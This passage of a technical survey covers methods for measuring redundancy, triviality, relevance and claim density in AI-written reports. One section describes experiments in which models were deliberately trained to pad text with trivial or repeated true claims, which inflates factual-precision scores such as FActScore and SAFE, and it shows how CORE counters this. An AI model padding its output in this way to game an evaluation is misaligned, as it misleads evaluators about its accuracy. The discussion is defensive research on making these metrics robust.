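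| 20-paragraph report | Share of paragraphs that are copies | Pairs that score 0 | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph appears twice | 5% | 1 | 3.98 |
| One paragraph appears seven times | 30% | 21 | 3.56 |
| Ten paragraphs appear twice each | 50% | 10 | 3.79 |

Half of the last report could be cut without losing any content, yet it scores better than the one with 30% copies, because seven copies of one paragraph form 21 matching pairs, while ten paragraphs that each appear twice form only ten. If every paragraph in a report of $k$ paragraphs appears exactly twice, the share of matching pairs is $1/(k-1)$, which shrinks as the report grows. With 100 paragraphs, such a report would score 3.96.

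Real paragraphs on one subject usually overlap a little, so actual scores are lower. Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in August and early September 2025 and used GPT-4o to judge the pairs.

| System | Average length in tokens | Redundancy score (higher means less repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
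| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports repeated themselves least and the longest most, though four systems are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between them. Averaging over pairs tends to favour long reports, so it can't explain Gemini's low score. Gemini's paragraphs probably overlapped in many places, which the average does detect.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs, so Fan and colleagues scored at most 30 pairs per report. Nine paragraphs form 36 pairs. They also left out the first and last paragraphs, because some repetition is acceptable in an introduction and a conclusion. A 20-paragraph report therefore has 18 eligible paragraphs, which form 153 pairs. If the program picks 30 of those at random, it has about a one in five chance of including the only duplicated pair. The report would score 3.87 if that pair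 were included and 4.00 if it were not.

Three experts also scored 120 reports written by Qwen's system. On a scale of 0 to 4, the judge's redundancy score differed from the experts' mean by 0.31 points on average. This error is more than half the gap between the best and worst systems in the table, so it is too large for comparing individual reports. Averages over 100 reports are steadier. The error may be larger on other reports, because Fan and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched the experts' scores on these same 120.

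In another test, the experts ranked three reports for each question, and the method produced the same ranking in 61.11% of cases. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time. But the ranking combined redundancy with quality, so the result doesn't show how well the redundancy score works by itself.

*Nomad* (2026), which presents a system that explores a topic and writes reports on it, adapts the method to pairs of whole sections. It reports how many pairs received each score from 0 to 4, not just the average. The first report in the table above would show one score of 0 and 189 scores of 4, so the reader could see that it contains one bad duplicate. The number of low-scoring pairs still doesn't show how much of the text is redundant, since the report with 30% copies has 21 zeros and the report with 50% copies has ten.

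### Asking a model to sort claims

To compute claim density, an evaluator needs the number of unique claims, which a score for pairs of paragraphs doesn't provide. To get this number, the evaluator starts from the list of extracted claims and identifies the ones that repeat another.

The simplest approach is to give the list to an LLM and ask it to mark the duplicates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvidFuse*, did this to compare ways of writing reports that combine text and charts. A model called Gemma-APS-7B first split each report into propositions, which are similar to atomic claims. An LLM then sorted the propositions into three groups:

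- Invalid propositions are false, invented or without a basis in the source data.
- Duplicate propositions repeat content that the report expresses elsewhere.
- Unique propositions are valid and add content of their own. (Lin and colleagues label this group "simplified information".)

The 60 report requests came from three collections of data stories, 20 from each. EvidFuse, the system Lin and colleagues propose, creates charts while it writes. In direct prompting, a model writes the whole report in one pass. The table gives averages per report for the larger of the two model setups, and the last column is the number of unique propositions divided by the report's length.

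| Data collection | Method | Tokens | Unique propositions | Unique per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau | Direct prompting | 880 | 16.35 | 1.86 |
| Tableau | EvidFuse | 2,004 | 18.85 | 0.94 |
| Our World in Data | Direct prompting | 1,037 | 14.95 | 1.44 |
| Our World in Data | EvidFuse | 2,133 | 18.40 | 0.86 |
| USAFacts | Direct prompting | 924 | 15.65 | 1.69 |
| USAFacts | EvidFuse | 2,310 | 20.40 | 0.88 |

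EvidFuse's reports contain more unique propositions than the directly prompted reports, and Lin and colleagues describe the analysis as denser. But EvidFuse's reports contain only 51 to 60% as many unique propositions per token. With the smaller setup, its reports on Tableau data grew to 4,071 tokens but still had an average of 18.85 unique propositions, or 0.46 per 100 tokens.

These counts seem low for reports full of statistics. One EvidFuse report, on why women live longer than men, gives four different figures in its first paragraph. An average of about 18 for a whole report suggests that the sorting model merged or rejected many specific statements. The unique count alone doesn't show whether those statements were duplicates, the model classed them as invalid, or it kept only the broader points.

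The same report also shows why sorting is difficult. It gives the gap in life expectancy in Belarus at least six times, four times as roughly 9.5 years and twice as 9.33. An evaluator could reasonably count these as one claim with some rounding or as two conflicting claims. A prompted model has to classify many such cases, and without a written rule it may classify them differently from one list to the next.

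### Similarity and thresholds

An embedding model makes the comparison more uniform. Like Semantic-F1, it represents each claim as a vector (a list of numbers). The program then computes the *cosine similarity* of two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction and is 1 when their directions are identical. It treats claims as repeats if their similarity is above a threshold the evaluator chooses, such as 0.90. This can catch paraphrases that share few words.

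A threshold can also merge claims that differ in one important detail. For example, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022 and again in May 2022. A report might state these two facts in sentences that differ only in the month. If the similarity exceeds the threshold, the program deletes one of them.

Raising the similarity threshold doesn't always separate repetition from contradiction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about funding for Fulbright grants with two edited versions. Changing two words without reversing the meaning gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Inserting "not", which did reverse the meaning, gave 0.98. Any threshold low enough to merge the first pair would also merge the second. An added word affects similarity less in a long sentence than in a short one, so this problem may be smaller for atomic claims.

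Embedding models often handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50%. The test excluded date comparisons, and matching an answer to a question is a different task from finding duplicates. But a year is also a four-digit number, so the result gives little reason to expect embeddings to distinguish between years.

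*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of the 24 models it tested, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. This is a likely reason that embedding-based methods can mistake claims that differ only in the year for repetition, since years such as 2023 and 2024 differ in only one character.

Even with accurate similarities, there may be no single way to group the claims. Consider three claims about a trial:

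- A: The drug lowered blood pressure in older patients.
- B: The drug lowered blood pressure and cholesterol in older patients.
- C: The drug lowered cholesterol in older patients.

A careful extractor would have split B, but the grammar check by Tran and colleagues would leave it whole because it doesn't split joined nouns. Similarity above a threshold is not *transitive*, so A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, this happens if the similarity is 0.92 between A and B, 0.91 between B and C, and 0.80 between A and C.

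The program therefore needs another rule for counting claims. If it merges all claims connected by a chain of matches, it counts one claim and loses the distinction between blood pressure and cholesterol. If it instead goes through the list in order and drops each claim that matches one it has already kept, the count depends on the order. Starting with A, it keeps A and C, drops B, and counts two claims. Starting with B, it drops A and C and counts one.

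Such errors matter most when the count is part of a training reward, as in Baichuan-M3, a medical language model whose reward uses claim clustering.

### Entailment and partial overlap

An entailment model checks whether one claim follows from another. "The Fed raised rates in March" does not follow from "The Fed raised rates in May", so a model that judges this correctly treats them as different claims. Entailment can also hold in only one direction. The claim that a drug lowered blood pressure and another measure entails the claim that it lowered blood pressure, but the second claim doesn't entail the first. CORE, a method for selecting unique claims, builds on such judgments.

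The count still depends on how the evaluator uses them, even when every judgment is correct. For a report that contains A, B and C, three plausible rules give three results:

| Rule | Claims that remain | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two claims if either entails the other | One group with A, B and C | 1 |
| Merge two claims only if each entails the other | A, B and C | 3 |
| Drop a claim if the remaining claims together entail it, starting with the longest | A and C | 2 |

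The first rule loses the distinction between blood pressure and cholesterol. The second removes only full paraphrases, so a model could raise its count by stating a fact and then restating parts of it. The third gives the most sensible answer here, but it requires the entailment model to combine several claims.

Comparing every claim with every other in both directions also takes a lot of computation. Sixty claims require 60 × 59 = 3,540 judgments, while an embedding model processes each claim only once. *Nomad* combines the two methods when it merges names for the same concept, such as "UAE" and "United Arab Emirates". It uses embeddings to find the most similar candidates and asks an LLM about only those. The same approach would work for claims, although a paraphrase that the embeddings missed would never reach the LLM.

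Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a degree of overlap. They compare claims by the questions that each can answer. If $s$ is the number of question-answer pairs that both claims can answer, and $t$ the number that at least one of them can answer, the distance between the claims is

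$$d = 1 - \frac{s}{t}$$

The distance is 0 if the claims answer exactly the same questions and 1 if they have none in common. In the trial example, A covers what happened to blood pressure, C covers what happened to cholesterol, and B covers both. The distance is therefore 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. These distances show that A and C do not overlap, even though each overlaps with a different half of B.

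Claypoole and colleagues then split overlapping claims into parts that are either identical or entirely separate, a procedure they call *orthogonalization*. The program starts with one claim and compares each new one with those it has already processed. When two overlap, it replaces them with the content unique to each and the content they share. A, B and C end up as the correct two statements, one about blood pressure and one about cholesterol.

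The method relies on large pretrained models for all judgments about overlap, so their errors carry over into the result. The distance also treats some contradictions as partial repeats. In an example from the paper, "the sky is blue" and "the sky is not blue" are 0.5 apart because both can answer the question "Is the sky blue?" Adding repetition to a text can also raise the count. If a report contains only B and the extractor leaves it whole, the count is one. Adding A, which contains no new information, makes the program split B and raises the count to two.

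### Repetition that helps the reader

Some repetition makes a report easier to use, even though it adds no claims. A summary lets readers decide whether to read the rest, and a conclusion brings together findings from different sections. A writer may also remind readers of a definition ten pages later, or return to an earlier example to make another point. Repetition is waste when readers would lose nothing if the writer deleted it.

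Most of the measures in this section can't distinguish purposeful repetition from redundancy. N-grams, compression, embeddings and entailment detect that content recurs, but don't account for where or why. The copied case reports in Lazem and Teahan's study counted as redundant by origin and by compression, even though they gave the model that checked each item direct access to the evidence.

One remedy is to exclude text by its position. Fan and colleagues leave the first and last paragraphs out of their pairs, so a one-paragraph introduction or conclusion doesn't count as repetition. A three-paragraph summary or a short recap at the end of a section can still count, and any padding in the excluded paragraphs is missed. *DEER* offers a more flexible starting point because it labels claims that repeat the report's own content wherever they occur. An evaluator would still have to decide which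 of those claims belong to a useful summary.

The other remedy is to have a model judge the purpose of the repetition. The instructions for DeepResearch-ReportEval exempt paragraphs that extend earlier ones and examples reused to explain different concepts. But their worked examples don't follow the second exemption consistently. One pair of paragraphs loses a point because both mention the Boston Marathon, even though one uses it to discuss physical endurance and the other mental resilience.

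In *TVIR* (2026), a judge rates the conciseness of a whole report from 1 to 10. Under the criteria, the judge should penalize repeated arguments, sentences or paragraphs only if they are "without added value", and should consider whether each section's content justifies its length. A judge that sees the whole report can recognise a summary, which a judge that sees only two paragraphs often can't. However, according to Fan and colleagues, a judge that sees the whole report is also more likely to miss repeats. An evaluator could combine the two methods by comparing pairs of paragraphs to find repeats, then asking a model with the full report whether each repeat serves a purpose.

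The choice affects claim density. Suppose the writer of the 1,000-word example report, which has 40 useful claims, adds a 100-word summary. Deduplication removes every claim in the summary, but its words still count towards the length, so density falls from 4.0 to 3.6 claims per 100 words. Padding of the same length would lower density by the same amount. To avoid this penalty, the evaluator must also leave the summary's words out of the total.

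## Discounting trivial and off-topic claims

A claim can be supported, appear only once in a text, and still be useless to the reader. "Song Kang has a name" and "Song Kang won't live forever" are both true, but neither helps someone who asked for a biography of Song Kang. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these sentences to show how easily a model can raise its factual precision. Even a text that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect precision score.

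Claims that are true of almost anyone are trivial. A filler claim can be informative without helping to answer the prompt. The year a drug company went public is filler in a report on the drug's side effects, but it may be essential in a report on the company. An evaluator can therefore recognise a trivial claim by knowing what kind of subject the text is about, but also needs the prompt to recognise filler.

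Trivial and off-topic claims both distort claim density, but trivial claims distort it more because they are short. "Song Kang has a name" contains one claim in five words, or 20 per 100 words, which is five times the density of the 1,000-word example report, with its 4.0 useful claims per 100 words.

### Weighting claims by surprise

CORE filters claims after extraction and before checking, so an evaluator can add it to FActScore, SAFE or a similar metric without changing the rest. It weights each claim by how surprising it is, then searches for the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another.

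The weights depend on a list of statements that are very likely to be true of any subject in the domain, which Jiang and colleagues call *bleached claims*. Their list for biographies has nine: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is known to somebody, and is a star. An evaluator can write such a list by hand or have an LLM generate it. If $H$ is the list and $c$ is an extracted claim, then

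$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

A claim that is certain given the list has a weight of 0. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.61.

To estimate the probability, CORE uses a model trained for *uncertain* natural language inference. Instead of a verdict on entailment, this model returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely one statement is if the other is true. Entailment models usually learn from short passages, so CORE does not give the model all nine statements together. It tests the claim against each one and keeps the lowest weight:

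$$w(c) \approx \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl(-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

A claim therefore has a low weight if even one statement on the list makes it likely. For example, "he has admirers" would probably get a low weight because "he is famous" makes it likely, even though "he breathes" barely affects its likelihood.

CORE makes two adjustments to exclude trivial claims. A claim with a weight of 0 doesn't change the total, so the program could still select it. CORE therefore subtracts a small amount $\epsilon$ from every weight, which makes the weight of a fully predictable claim negative. It also excludes any claim that a standard entailment model judges to follow from a statement on the list. Jiang and colleagues added this check because they consider it an easier task than estimating a probability.

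The selection is an integer program. The variable $x_i$ is 1 if the program keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it drops it:

$$\text{maximize} \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i$$

A further constraint requires at least a share $p$ of the selected claims to follow from their source passages. This limits claims that the extractor invented, such as "Rights are civil", while allowing for some errors by the entailment model.

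### The Apollo 11 example

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the selection with a sentence which states that Michael Collins is a retired American astronaut and was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. An extractor might turn the second half into four claims:

- A: He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969.
- B: He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.
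- C: He was the Command Module Pilot.
- D: He was a pilot.

Each claim entails all those below it, so the program can keep only one. If all claims had the same weight, it could choose any of the four, including "He was a pilot", which would lose most of the content. With surprise weights, it chooses A, because a more specific claim can't be more probable than a claim it entails.

The paper gives no probabilities for this example, so the ones below are invented. The table also includes the claim that Collins is American, from the first half of the sentence, and the claim that he is famous, as if the text had said so.

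| Claim | Invented probability | Weight | Does CORE keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | Yes |
| B: Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | 0.0002 | 8.52 | No, A entails it |
| C: Command Module Pilot | 0.001 | 6.91 | No, A entails it |
| D: A pilot | 0.02 | 3.91 | No, A entails it |
| American | 0.3 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Famous | 1 | 0 | No, it is on the list |

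The program keeps two of the six extracted claims. With equal weights, it would have kept three, because no other claim in the table entails that he is famous.

The weights only determine which claims the program selects. The evaluator then checks these claims, and each counts equally towards precision, so "American" counts as much as the whole Apollo claim.

CORE also penalizes wrong details more heavily. If the text gave the year as 1968, A would be false and the other five claims true, so precision without CORE would be 5/6, or 0.83. With CORE, one of the two selected claims would be false, so precision would be 0.50. This prevents a model from offsetting a wrong detail with vaguer versions of the same claim. But CORE also gives no credit for the correct information that Collins flew on Apollo 11 as Command Module Pilot.

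CORE treats a claim as trivial only if something on the list makes it likely. The biography list contains nothing about occupations, so "Adil Rami plays football" would probably count as informative, even in a biography that has already introduced him as a footballer. The entailment rule would remove it only if another selected claim entailed it. An evaluator who scores many biographies of footballers could add "the subject is a footballer" to the list. Similarly, for a report written for specialists such as cardiologists, the list could include the basic facts of their field, so that the report gets no credit for restating them.

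### Testing CORE on empty biographies

To test whether a model could score well with trivial or repetitive text, Jiang and colleagues wrote two kinds of biography by hand for five people. One kind contained only trivial claims, such as that the person has a name and can move. The other repeated an easy fact in different words. The repetitive biography of Kalki Koechlin, for example, states about twenty times that she is Indian, in sentences such as "Kalki Koechlin comes from India" and "Kalki Koechlin is an Indian citizen".

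They used these examples to prompt Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, to write more texts of both kinds. The subjects came from a set of 1,024 people, balanced by how well known they were and where they came from. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2 on these texts so that the models would write the same way when given FActScore's ordinary biography prompt. The table gives the factual precision of Mistral's texts, first without CORE and then with it.

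| Subject matter and metric | Normal text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, FActScore with Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 53.9% → 48.3% | 75.9% → 43.6% | 78.1% → 26.0% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
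| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

Without CORE, the empty texts scored higher than the normal ones in every row. The advantage was largest for biographies, where Mistral made many mistakes, and almost disappeared in medicine, where its normal answers already scored 83.4%. Trivial claims therefore raise a model's score most on subjects where its normal answers are least accurate. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% on biographies with trivial text, well above Mistral's 54.0% for real biographies. Its repetitive biographies scored just 35.4%, probably because repeating a fact raises the score only if the fact is true.

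With CORE, normal text had the highest score in every row. The score for GPT-2's trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%. CORE removed most of their claims before the check, so the low score doesn't mean that nearly all of them were false. The near-zero scores suggest that a text with no remaining claims counts as zero.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from normal responses, had GPT-3.5 falsify each with a probability of one half, and then added sentences from the models trained to write badly. With fewer than ten added sentences, the damaged texts had a higher FActScore than the originals. For example, a text with ten true and ten false claims has a precision of 0.50, and adding ten trivial true claims raises it to 20/30, or 0.67, without removing any errors. With CORE, the damaged texts never scored higher than the clean ones.

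These 2024 results come from models that were small even then, and a better model would gain less from trivial claims because its normal text contains fewer errors. But the weakness is in the metric, so any later model could still raise its score with claims like "Song Kang has a name".

The experiment is less informative about how well CORE would handle other kinds of empty text. The hand-written examples include claims that the person exists, breathes, and is known to somebody, all of which are on the list of bleached claims. A vague text that avoided those phrases, such as one stating that a politician "worked on several important issues", would be a harder test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't guarantee protection against every form of adversarial text and that it depends on the accuracy of its entailment models. When they replaced the main entailment model with two others,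 the scores correlated at 0.98 or above, but they tested this only on Mistral's normal biographies.

CORE also lowered scores on ordinary text, by 0.4 to 5.6 points in most rows but by 12.1 points in medicine. One possible reason is that CORE tends to keep surprising claims, which may be more likely to be wrong than the safe ones it drops. The experiment had no human judgments of which claims should be kept, so it can't show whether the lower medical score is more accurate.

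### Measuring how much a claim rules out

A text can also lose information gradually, even if no sentence is as empty as "Song Kang has a name". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) needed to measure this loss in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* because their method, Selective Abstraction, deliberately makes text vaguer.

The method splits a response into atomic claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For a claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly general versions. The program keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text. One example is gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor.

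| Confidence threshold | What the text states about his birth | Supported claims | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 30.2% | 100% |
| 75 | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| 98 | The 1890s | 83.3% | 17.9% |

Precision alone would rank the last version first by a wide margin, even though it contains the trivial sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The final column shows what the reader loses.

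To compute that column, the evaluator removes the name from each claim and counts how many subjects of the same kind the rest of the claim would fit. For "Alan Turing was born in London", it counts the people born in London among all people. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ the set that fits claim $c$, the information in the claim is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

If every member of a set is equally likely, the logarithm of the set's size is its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. $I(c)$ is therefore the share of the initial uncertainty that the claim removes. An automated agent gets the counts for each claim by querying Wikidata, a public database. At the time of the study, the database contained 12,352,844 people, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London.

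This measure looks different from CORE's weight, but the formula can be rewritten as

$$I(c) = \frac{-\log\bigl(|E_c|/|E|\bigr)}{\log |E|}$$

The fraction $|E_c|/|E|$ is the probability that the claim is true of a person drawn at random. The formula's numerator is therefore the same "minus log probability" that CORE uses, and the denominator scales it to a maximum of 1. The table lists both, calculated from the Wikidata counts.

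| Claim | People it fits | Minus log probability | Information $I(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 | 0 |
| Was born in England | 135,340 | 4.51 | 0.28 |
| Was born in London | 20,313 | 6.41 | 0.39 |
| Something true of one person only | 1 | 16.33 | 1 |

The practical difference between CORE and the method of Goren and colleagues is the source of the probability. CORE relies on an entailment model and a list of obvious statements, so it can be applied to any sentence, but its individual weights are hard to verify. Goren and colleagues use counts that anyone can look up, but the claim has to describe a set that the database can count. This works for places of birth but is much harder for a claim such as "the drug lowered blood pressure more in patients over 65", which names no obvious set to count.

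CORE uses its weights to choose claims and then counts the chosen ones equally, while Goren and colleagues add up the information in all distinct claims. An evaluator could use that sum, instead of the number of claims, as the numerator of claim density. "Born in London" would then count for more than "born in England", and a trivial claim would add nothing, so no filter would be needed. But adding the values assumes that the claims don't overlap. If a text contained both claims and deduplication missed the overlap, the sum would be 0.67, although the two claims together contain only 0.39.

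Goren and colleagues tested the Wikidata counts on 500 cases by asking an AI agent with web access to estimate the same numbers independently. The information values from the two sources had a correlation of 0.75 and were within 0.05 of each other in 50.6% of cases. The average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the gap between "born in London" and "born in England", so the measure is too rough to compare individual claims. With overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative, the average difference was only +0.027, so errors should partly cancel over a whole text. A comparison with one human's estimates for 100 of the cases gave similar results.

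Goren and colleagues also acknowledge that treating every entity as equally likely is a simplification, and that fields such as medicine and law would need their own definitions of information. Within those limits, they found that making uncertain claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them at the same level of retained information. Averaged across levels of retained information and over five models, the error rate was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on questions about other subjects.

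A surprising claim may still not be useful. The number of the house where Turing was born would apply to very few people and so score high, but hardly any reader needs it. Neither measure can identify filler, because neither takes the question into account.

### Relevance of individual claims

The usual way to find filler is to show a model the question and one claim and ask whether the claim is relevant. But the model may interpret "relevant" differently from how it was intended. According to Jung and colleagues, SAFE avoids this by using the made-up labels "Foo" and "Not Foo". The prompt defines "Foo", and since the word has no ordinary meaning that would fit, the model has to rely on the definition.

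Jung and colleagues use the same labels in their pipeline for medical conclusions. GPT-5-mini receives the question, the claim and the claim's source paragraph, writes out its reasoning, and then assigns a label. A claim is "Foo" if it contributes directly to the answer or provides useful background. Generic replies, comments about the text itself, and indirect inferences are "Not Foo", and the pipeline discards them.

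The prompt also instructs the model to keep claims that provide background, such as a statement that a treatment needs more high-quality research. But that statement is true of a great many treatments, so an evaluator who put it on CORE's list would exclude it as trivial. Either decision is defensible, because the statement is predictable but helps readers of a medical review judge how far to trust the findings. Filters for triviality and relevance can therefore conflict, and an evaluator who uses both has to decide which has priority.

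CORE can include relevance by multiplying a claim's weight by 1 if the sentence it came from is relevant and by 0 if it isn't. This handles both problems in one calculation, but it gives every claim from the same sentence the same relevance score. Keeping or dropping a claim with a weight of 0 also makes no difference to the program's objective, so an implementation would need to exclude irrelevant claims explicitly or give them slightly negative weights.

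A filter's effect on the score depends on the metric. Jung and colleagues compute precision only on the claims that remain, so irrelevant claims count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A conclusion with 10 relevant claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 whether it also contains 2 irrelevant claims or 50. Claim density does penalise digressions, because it excludes irrelevant claims from the numerator but still counts their words in the length.

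### Which sentences matter

A claim can be relevant to a question without helping to answer it. In the long answer about electric fields in Gaussian, a relevance filter would probably have accepted most of the claims about field syntax, even though they did little to solve the user's problem.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, use a stricter test to train a model for professional research in law, tax and journalism. One of their rewards has a judge model decide whether each atomic claim is relevant to the question, to discourage padding. Another, called materiality, works on sentences. The judge reads the whole report and gives every sentence one of three labels:

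- *Material* sentences would change the advice if the writer removed them.
- *Supporting* sentences help to back up the advice.
- *Non-essential* sentences are ones that the report could do without.

Chen and colleagues define only the first label in detail, so the other two are used here in their ordinary sense. Suppose a client asks whether it is too late to sue over a broken contract. The length of the time limit is material, and a court decision that explains when the limit starts to run may be material or supporting. A remark that most countries have such limits is loosely relevant but non-essential.

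Each label has a numerical weight, and the reward is the average over all $n$ sentences:

$$\text{materiality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(\text{label of sentence } i)$$

Suppose material, supporting and non-essential sentences have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. A report with 10 material, 20 supporting and 10 non-essential sentences scores (10 + 10 + 0)/40 = 0.50. Deleting the non-essential sentences raises the score to 20/30 = 0.67, as intended. But deleting all the supporting sentences as well raises it to 1.00, even though the client no longer gets the reasons for the advice.

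Like factual precision, an average of this kind favours short texts, so it needs to be balanced by another measure. Chen and colleagues use a completeness reward, which measures how many points from an expert's list the report covers. The list includes helpful points as well as required ones, so deleting explanations can lower this reward while raising materiality.

The sentence is also a coarse unit. "The time limit has expired, and such limits have a long history" would probably count as material because removing the whole sentence would change the advice, so the padding in its second half would go unpenalized. Labeling individual claims would catch the padding, but a judge would then have to decide the effect of removing half a sentence. An evaluator could use both levels, first discarding non-essential sentences and then checking the claims in the rest.

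### Finding off-topic sections

Judging claims or sentences one at a time doesn't show how off-topic material is distributed. In the example report, 8 of the 48 unique, supported claims were off topic. The density would be 4.0 whether those 8 were scattered through the text or made up most of one section. Scattered asides call for light editing, while an off-topic section can be cut entirely.

To find such a section, an evaluator can apply the relevance filter to all the claims and then group the results by section. Two figures are useful for each section: the share of its unique, supported claims that are relevant, and the number of relevant claims per 100 words. Here is one way in which the example report could divide:

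| Section | Words | Unique, supported claims | Relevant claims | Share relevant | Relevant claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Whole report | 1,000 | 48 | 40 | 83% | 4.0 |

Section 4 contains seven of the eight off-topic claims. Deleting it would leave 38 relevant claims in 800 words, raising the density to 4.75 per 100 words. It would also remove two useful claims, which could move to another section.

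The share of relevant claims and the density detect different faults. A section full of facts about the wrong subject has a low share. A section of vague prose may contain only two claims, both relevant, so its share is 100% but its density is low. The share is less reliable for short sections, because in a section with three claims, one mistake by the filter changes it by 33 percentage points.

A more direct test would apply the materiality question to whole sections instead of sentences. A judge would read the report with and without a section and decide whether the answer to the user's question had changed. This would catch a section like the one on field syntax, where each claim seems relevant but the whole adds little to the answer, but it requires an extra reading of the report for every section. If two sections make the same important point, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged,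 so the evaluator should check for repetition first.

It is unclear whether any published metric reports such a figure. CORE, SAFE, Jung and colleagues' pipeline and the two Thomson rewards all work on claims or sentences. *TVIR* comes closer, since its judge assesses whether each section's content justifies its length, but it gives only one conciseness grade for the whole report, which doesn't show which section to cut.

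### Background that readers need

The main objection to all these filters is that background can look off topic and still be necessary. A patient with kidney disease might ask whether a painkiller is safe. If the report includes a section on how the kidneys remove drugs from the blood that doesn't mention the painkiller, most of the section's claims might fail a relevance filter. But without that section, the patient may not understand why the report recommends a lower dose.

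The objection is strongest against filters that receive only the question and one claim. Jung and colleagues' filter also receives the surrounding paragraph and instructions to keep background. This suits the roughly paragraph-length conclusions they study, but in a ten-page report, the sentence that makes the background necessary may come several sections later. And if the instructions are too loose, almost any true statement about kidneys could pass as background to a question about kidney disease.

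The materiality reward handles this better because its judge is given the full report and can recognise when a later recommendation relies on an earlier explanation. Its intermediate label also gives background some credit, but less than the answer. However, adding a supporting sentence to a report of mostly material sentences still lowers the average, so training on this reward alone would favour cutting useful explanations.

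A more precise criterion would be whether anything in the answer depends on the background. Part of a method for checking this already exists. To assess factuality, Chen and colleagues have a judge decide whether a claim that lacks support of its own follows from claims that have already passed the check, and they record which claims support which. An evaluator could use similar links to assess relevance, keeping a background claim if a relevant claim relies on it. This would protect premises but not definitions. For example, a patient may need to know what a kidney function test measures to understand the advice to reduce the dose, even though that explanation isn't a premise of the advice.

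Evaluators can reasonably count background claims in doubtful cases and report the density with and without them. If all 8 off-topic claims in the example report were background, the two figures would be 4.8 and 4.0 claims per 100 words, which would show readers how much the decision changes the result. A training reward must be a single number, so the decision affects what the model learns to write.

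The right decision also depends on the reader. A kidney specialist who asked about the same painkiller would already know everything in the section, so the same 200 words would be padding. Prompts often don't state how much the user knows, so an evaluator can name a reader in the filter's instructions, such as a patient without medical training, and add what that reader already knows to the list of obvious statements. The same report can then have a different density for each reader.

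## Dividing by length

The last operation in computing claim density is simple arithmetic, but it favours very short texts, and better extraction or filtering can't correct that.

### Knowledge Density

Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *OmniThink*, introduced Knowledge Density together with their system, which writes its articles from web searches. They had noticed that an earlier system, STORM, often repeated itself. Its article on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, mentions several times that DeepMind developed it. Their score is

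$$KD = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} U(k_i)}{L}$$

where $N$ is the number of atomic claims in the article, $U(k_i)$ is 1 if claim $i$ is unique and 0 if it isn't, and $L$ is the length of the text. FActScore's software splits the article into claims with the help of GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then removes the duplicates.

The formula counts every unique claim, whether or not it is supported or relevant, so a false or off-topic claim counts as much as a useful one. One of the paper's sample articles, on artificial general intelligence, has a section on the European Union's digital strategies of 2020 and another on error correction in quantum computers. Every new claim in those sections counts towards Knowledge Density. Xi and colleagues used a judge model to rate relevance separately.

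They compared OmniThink with four other methods on 100 topics, using four different models to write the articles.

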